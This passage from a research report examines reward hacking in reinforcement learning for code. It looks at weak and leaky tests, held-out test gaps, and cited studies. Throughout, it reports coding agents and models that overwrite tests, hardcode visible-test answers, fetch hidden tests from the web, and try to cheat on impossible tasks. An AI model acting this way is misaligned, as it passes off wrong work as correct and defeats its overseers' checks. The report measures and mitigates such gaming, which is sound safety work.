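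| | Qwen, 1.5B | DeepSeek, 1.3B | Llama, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between leakiness and wrongly rewarded programs | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra share of such programs on leaky exercises, in points | 43.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 |
| Share of them confirmed to be really wrong | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |

The last row shows that the extra tests are flawed too. For the Qwen model, Zhang classified all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests, and fewer than half were clearly wrong. Others had failed because of invalid inputs, ambiguous instructions, time limits or a faulty reference solution. In one exercise, the task is to find the length of the longest run of capital letters. The reference solution keeps the latest run instead of the longest, so it gives 0 for "Aaa", where the answer is 1. Because of this error, 48 of the exercise's 102 extra tests have the wrong expected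 output.

### Why stronger tests added so little

Training rewards were 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the extra ones, nearly all because the original tests were weaker and rewarded more programs. Program quality was about the same. During training, 50.4% of the programs from the runs with extra tests passed those tests, and 50.0% of the programs from the runs with the original tests passed both sets.

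GRPO helps explain why the quality was so similar. In the counting task, a weak test with n = 6 gives programs that misread the task the same advantage as correct ones. But if other programs in the group crash, that advantage is positive, so the correct programs still become more likely.

The damage is worse when every passing program is wrong, because then only wrong programs are rewarded. According to the extra tests, this happened in 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed. Fixing the tests for just 18 of the 250 exercises would remove about half of the wrongly rewarded programs, although for some of these the extra tests need fixing instead.

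An average over 292 problems could hide worse results on particular kinds of problem. On the 47 held-out exercises with leaky tests, the Qwen models trained on the extra tests were 1.60 points ahead, with almost no difference on the other exercises. But Zhang chose this comparison after seeing the data, and the DeepSeek models differed by 1.39 points in the other direction.

Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected mistakes the models already made, and that the models did not learn to exploit the tests. Wrong programs received about the same share of the rewards at the start of training as at the end. In the exercise that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the policy had not converged on a single trick. A search for signs of deliberate cheating found none. The best evidence is that in nine of the 11 cases examined, among programs that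 passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, the typical wrong outputs were at least as common before training as after.

### How far the result extends

Zhang repeated the experiment with 800 steps for the DeepSeek and Llama models, and the share of rewarded programs that were wrong still didn't grow. The DeepSeek result is fairly solid. The Llama runs varied so much that a rise of about four percentage points would have gone undetected 63% of the time.

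The other limits are harder to get around. All the models had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, and a weak policy may never find a loophole that a stronger one would. Rajan's stronger attacker found more loopholes in the same tests. The exercises were also short, and Zhang cites *SpecBench*, in which the gap between passing the visible checks and doing the task properly grew by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The 800-step runs reused the same 250 exercises, so they provide little evidence about other tasks.

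The effect of errors on training also depends on their pattern. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, consistent false positives could stall training or make it collapse, depending on which wrong answers the checker accepted. MBPP's errors may be of a less harmful kind.

### Using an anchor with known errors

An anchor that sometimes accepts wrong programs can still reject many other wrong programs, so it works well as a condition that every program must meet, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof of correctness. An anchor that rejects correct programs is riskier in that role, because one bad test can remove the reward from every correct solution. Most of the flawed tasks in OpenAI's audits reject correct solutions, although some in SWE-bench Pro have weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Repairing or dropping tasks that reject correct solutions before training is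 safer than hoping that other tests will outweigh the bad ones.

Fixed errors are also easier to repair than errors that change with the policy, because an auditor can find them once and correct them for every later run. Finding them can take little compute. Zhang's check needs only 16 programs per exercise and no training, but it does need a stronger set of tests to compare against. If neither set of tests for the counting task included a case with n in the list, the misread program would pass both, and the check would give the exercise a leakiness of zero.

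## Measurement: held-out human-written tests as a check on training

Human-written tests kept out of the reward can reveal that a policy's reward is rising faster than the quality of its programs, even if they contain some of the errors described above. The measure is a subtraction:

gap = pass rate on the reward tests − pass rate on the held-out tests

Suppose researchers measure a policy before and after training on 200 held-out tasks that have both kinds of tests.

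| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward tests | 70% | 95% |
| Held-out tests | 55% | 57% |
| Gap | 15 points | 38 points |

Judging by the reward tests alone, the policy improved by 25 points. The held-out tests show a gain of 2 points, and even that is uncertain. With 200 tasks, the 95% margin of error around 57% is

1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 / 200) = 0.069

or about 7 points, so real accuracy may have risen slightly, stayed the same or fallen. The 23-point growth in the gap is too large to be noise of this kind.

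Using the same tasks both times makes the comparison more precise. If 10% of the tasks went from fail to pass and 8% went from pass to fail, the margin on the 2-point gain is about 6 points, compared with about 10 for two separate sets of tasks. Cutting the margin to 2 points would still take about 1,700 tasks. These margins leave out differences between training runs, which only repeated runs can measure.

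### Why the starting gap says little

In most training setups, there is a gap between pass rates on the reward tests and the held-out tests before training begins, often because one set is stricter. For example, a program that handles 99% of inputs correctly has a 95% chance of passing all of five random tests but only a 37% chance of passing all of 100. The gap for such programs would be 58 points even if the reward tests were all correct and no program was gaming them. The gap's size relative to its starting value is therefore what matters, along with whether it keeps growing.

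A gap of zero isn't reassuring either. When both sets of tests grade the same programs,

gap = share passing only the reward tests − share passing only the held-out tests

and the two shares can cancel out. In the counting task, suppose the only reward test uses the list [3, 5, 5, 8] with n = 5 and wrongly expects 1. Half of the policy's programs have the misreading and half are correct. The misread half passes the reward test and the correct half passes the held-out tests, so both pass rates are 50% and the gap is zero, although the reward is wrong for every program. Once training has raised the misread share to 80%, the pass rates are 80% and 20%, and the gap is 60 points. Reporting the two shares separately would have revealed the problem at the start.

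### Weak tests, ordinary bugs and gaming

A growing gap shows that the reward overstates progress, but not why. The reward tests may be too weak, the programs may have ordinary bugs, or the policy may be writing programs that pass the tests without doing the task. These causes overlap, since a bug adds to the gap only if the reward tests miss it, but the remedies differ. Better tests help with the first two. If the policy can tamper with its tests, the environment has to prevent that.

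Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, warn that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of gaming, because ordinary errors have the same effect. When they tested models on HumanEval, they therefore had another model, GPT-5-nano, check each solution for fixed return values or answers copied from the visible tests. They counted only confirmed cases, as a share of the solutions that passed the visible tests. Including solutions that failed those tests would make a weak model look honest because it rarely passes anything.

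*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) provides a small count of how often each explanation applies. The researchers gave 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems to three coding agents built on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. The agents could read and edit the visible tests, but the researchers hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. On nine ambiguous problems, the tests either rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's own rules. In total, 14 submissions passed all the visible tests and failed at least one hidden test.

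| Explanation | 145 clear problems | 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt, too slow or missing an edge case | 4 | 0 |
| Partial solution that happens to suit the tests | 3 | 0 |
| Gaming | 2 | 5 |

On the clear problems, fewer than a quarter of these submissions gamed the tests. The four honest attempts each failed only one hidden test, so the number of failures may help separate bugs from gaming. On the ambiguous problems, all five submissions gamed the tests. Some of those problems were almost impossible to pass without gaming, so flawed human-written tests can encourage it too.

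### Held-out tests and model judges

Gabor and colleagues also asked language models to judge the submissions using the problem statement and the code. On the clear problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and caught every case the researchers knew of. The hidden tests flagged the four honest attempts and missed three partial solutions that passed every test. Adding the hidden tests to the judge therefore barely improved detection.

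This is good evidence for using a judge on contest problems, but the sample had only 12 confirmed cases. Apart from spot checks, the researchers reviewed only submissions that some method had flagged, so a case that every method missed would probably not appear in the results. Gabor and colleagues also cite *ImpossibleBench*, in which judges did substantially worse on repairs to real software than on contest problems.

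A judge that looks only for gaming also has a narrower scope than held-out tests. If a program counts only values below n because of an honest misreading, the judge should let it through, and a judge with the same misreading wouldn't notice the mistake. A held-out test with n in the list fails the program in both cases. The agents in *EvilGenie* also weren't trained against the judge. In Zhou's experiment, where a judge supplied the reward, the policy learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted.

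Hidden tests can still reduce the number of submissions the judge has to review. On the clear problems, only one gaming submission passed every hidden test, and it had altered the test script but also solved the problem correctly. Researchers who only want to find wrong programs that game the tests could therefore run the hidden tests first and send the judge only the submissions that fail. This would miss the partial solutions that pass every hidden test.

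### Following the gap through training

*EvilGenie* measures finished agents, so it can't show how a gap between visible and hidden test results develops during training. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tracks this gap in a training experiment. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, received faulty programs with some of their tests, and its reward depended on passing those tests. The visible pass rate soon approached 100%, while the hidden pass rate levelled off at about 32%, leaving a gap of about 68 points.

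Rule-based checks of the code point to gaming as a cause. As the gap grew, more of the programs stored the answers to the visible tests. Under ordinary training, the model's written reasoning almost never mentioned this, so reading it alone would have missed the gaming. A 12-billion-parameter version showed similar trends. Weak tests don't always lead to more gaming during training, as Zhang found with MBPP.

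*Countdown-Code* removes most of the uncertainty about the cause by using a task with an exact check. The model must combine several numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, but it can also change the test file or the problem itself. The reward depends on whether the tests pass, while the researchers separately check whether the expression solves the original problem. A wrong answer can pass only if the model has tampered with a file, so every such pass is gaming.

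Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with GRPO on this task, and two learned to game it. They then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and repeated the GRPO training. All of these solutions passed the tests, but about 1.2% did so by gaming them. After the second round of GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gamed the tests in 96% of its answers, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero. In the models that learned to game, the reward rose while real accuracy stalled or fell, so these runs would have looked successful if judged by the reward alone.

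*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* uses a coding environment in which Qwen3-4B can overwrite the tests that evaluate it. In such a setup, a solution counts as gaming if it passes the evaluation function that the model wrote but fails the ground-truth tests. If the reward comes from the ground-truth tests unless the model overwrites them, a program with an ordinary bug and no overwritten tests fails both the reward check and the ground-truth tests. The gap between the two pass rates then measures only gaming.

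Even this definition misses a correct program that also overwrites the tests. The program passes the held-out tests and adds nothing to the gap, but the policy may still be learning to overwrite tests, which would matter on a task it can't solve. Researchers need to record both the gap and any attempts to change the tests.

### Long coding tasks

On larger projects, the gap can become very wide without any tampering. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests check combinations of the same features. The agents repeatedly revised their programs using the visible test results, without further model training.

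Nearly every agent scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. With Claude Code, the average gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 points, depending on the search method. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among tasks over 25,000 lines.

The section on audits mentions a 28-point rise per tenfold increase in code size. The main text gives 27 points and applies the figure to the 90th percentile, which only a tenth of runs exceed, so it describes how bad the worst runs get, not how much the typical gap grows. Code size is also a rough predictor, with an R² of 0.21.

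A large gap on a long project more likely means that the program's parts don't work together than that the agent cheated. Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking because the hidden tests demand nothing beyond the specification, but this is too broad, for the reason Khalifa and colleagues give. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its features worked separately but failed when a query combined them. Zhao and colleagues say that this was not deliberate, and their review of the programs found that deliberate exploits were rare.

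They also tried adding tests of combined features to the visible set. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that weak tests had been a major cause. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed, probably because the agents couldn't build what the additional tests required. Repeating a run with stronger visible tests is therefore a useful way to tell whether a gap comes from weak tests or a lack of ability.

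### Figures from AI developers

AI developers sometimes publish hidden-test results for their own models, but these results can be hard for outsiders to interpret. Gabor and colleagues compare their results with Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also covers earlier models. On a set of coding tasks prone to gaming, Claude Sonnet 4 failed the hidden tests 5% of the time and triggered Anthropic's classifier for gaming 14% of the time. Both figures were 1% for Sonnet 4.5.

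The denominator of the card's 5% figure is unclear. In *EvilGenie*, six of Sonnet 4's submissions on the clear problems, or 4.2%, passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. Those six make up 8.7% of the submissions that passed the visible tests. Two of the six were honest attempts, so neither percentage is a rate of gaming. To let outsiders compare models, a developer would need to publish the denominator, the number of tasks and some review of the failures.

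A more recent figure comes from impossible tasks, where any attempt to pass counts as cheating. According to All Things How, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of them by default, and on 12.5% when its instructions discouraged cheating. These rates measure how readily a model games tests when it can't succeed honestly, so they may be a poor guide to the gap on ordinary tasks.

### How held-out tests lose their independence

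Each time researchers use held-out results to make a decision, the tests become less independent of the model they measure. The most common case is choosing a checkpoint, a version of the policy saved during training. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 57%, and researchers measure each on 200 tasks, giving a standard error of 3.5 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 6.5 points too high on average, or 63.5%. Checkpoints from one run make many of the same mistakes, which reduces this effect. With a correlation of 0.75 between their errors, the best score would still be about 3 points too high.

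That is more than the held-out gain in the example at the start of this section. Shafayat and colleagues recommend early stopping to prevent collapse under majority voting, but it carries the same risk. Researchers can avoid this risk by choosing the checkpoint with one set of held-out tasks and reporting its accuracy on another. The second set stays independent only if nobody chooses again after seeing the result.

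Selecting by the reward tests can do much more damage than this. In one *SpecBench* run, an agent first wrote a real C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a program that stored the answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of those and none of the hidden ones. The search method, AIDE, chose the second program because its visible score was higher. The hidden tests exposed the mistake because AIDE had not used them to choose.

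Held-out tests can also leak. If a test or its reference solution is on the public internet, later training data may include it, and a model may then pass by reproducing a memorized answer, as GPT-5.2 apparently did on SWE-bench Verified. An agent with internet access can also find the answers during the evaluation. Cursor, which makes a code editor, describes one agent that found a web page with the hidden tests and the correct fix for its task, and another that obtained hidden test files and used them to produce the required output.

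Leaks of this kind make the gap smaller, because a policy that learns the held-out answers raises its held-out pass rate along with its reward. The run then looks better than it is. New tasks that are kept offline and written after the training data was collected are the safest check.

Held-out tests also lose independence, less obviously, when researchers use them to find gaming and then penalise it in the reward. In *Countdown-Code*, a passing answer normally earns 1, but the penalised version gives it 1 − p if it is actually wrong. Penalties of 0.25 to 0.75 brought gaming in the heavily affected Qwen2.5-7B model below 20%, and real accuracy continued to improve. At p = 1, a wrong answer would earn nothing, so the policy would be training on the true check.

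Training against the true check does no harm in *Countdown-Code*, because that check is exact and leaves nothing to exploit, but a limited set of hidden tests leaves gaps. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs game the reward and the hidden tests catch 90 of them. If penalties eliminate the kinds of gaming that the tests catch, the measured rate falls to zero while ten gaming programs remain. Those ten now earn more reward than the programs that were caught, so further training can make them more common while the measured rate stays at zero.

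Researchers can apply the penalty without using the held-out tests in training. Khalifa and colleagues point out that, in their environment, comparing the files before and after an answer is enough to detect tampering, even without knowing the right answer. Researchers can then keep a separate measure of correctness out of training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* reports that the best methods kept performance comparable to that of models trained without the loophole, with no significant increase in gaming. It also reports problems with imperfect detection and large differences between runs, so researchers still need to check each run independently, even if the penalty worked in an earlier one.

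Khalifa and colleagues ran such a check on HumanEval, which was not used in training. The share of visible-test passes that came from gaming fell from 38% without a penalty to 15% with the largest one. The penalty reduced gaming on tasks it had not covered, but did not eliminate it.
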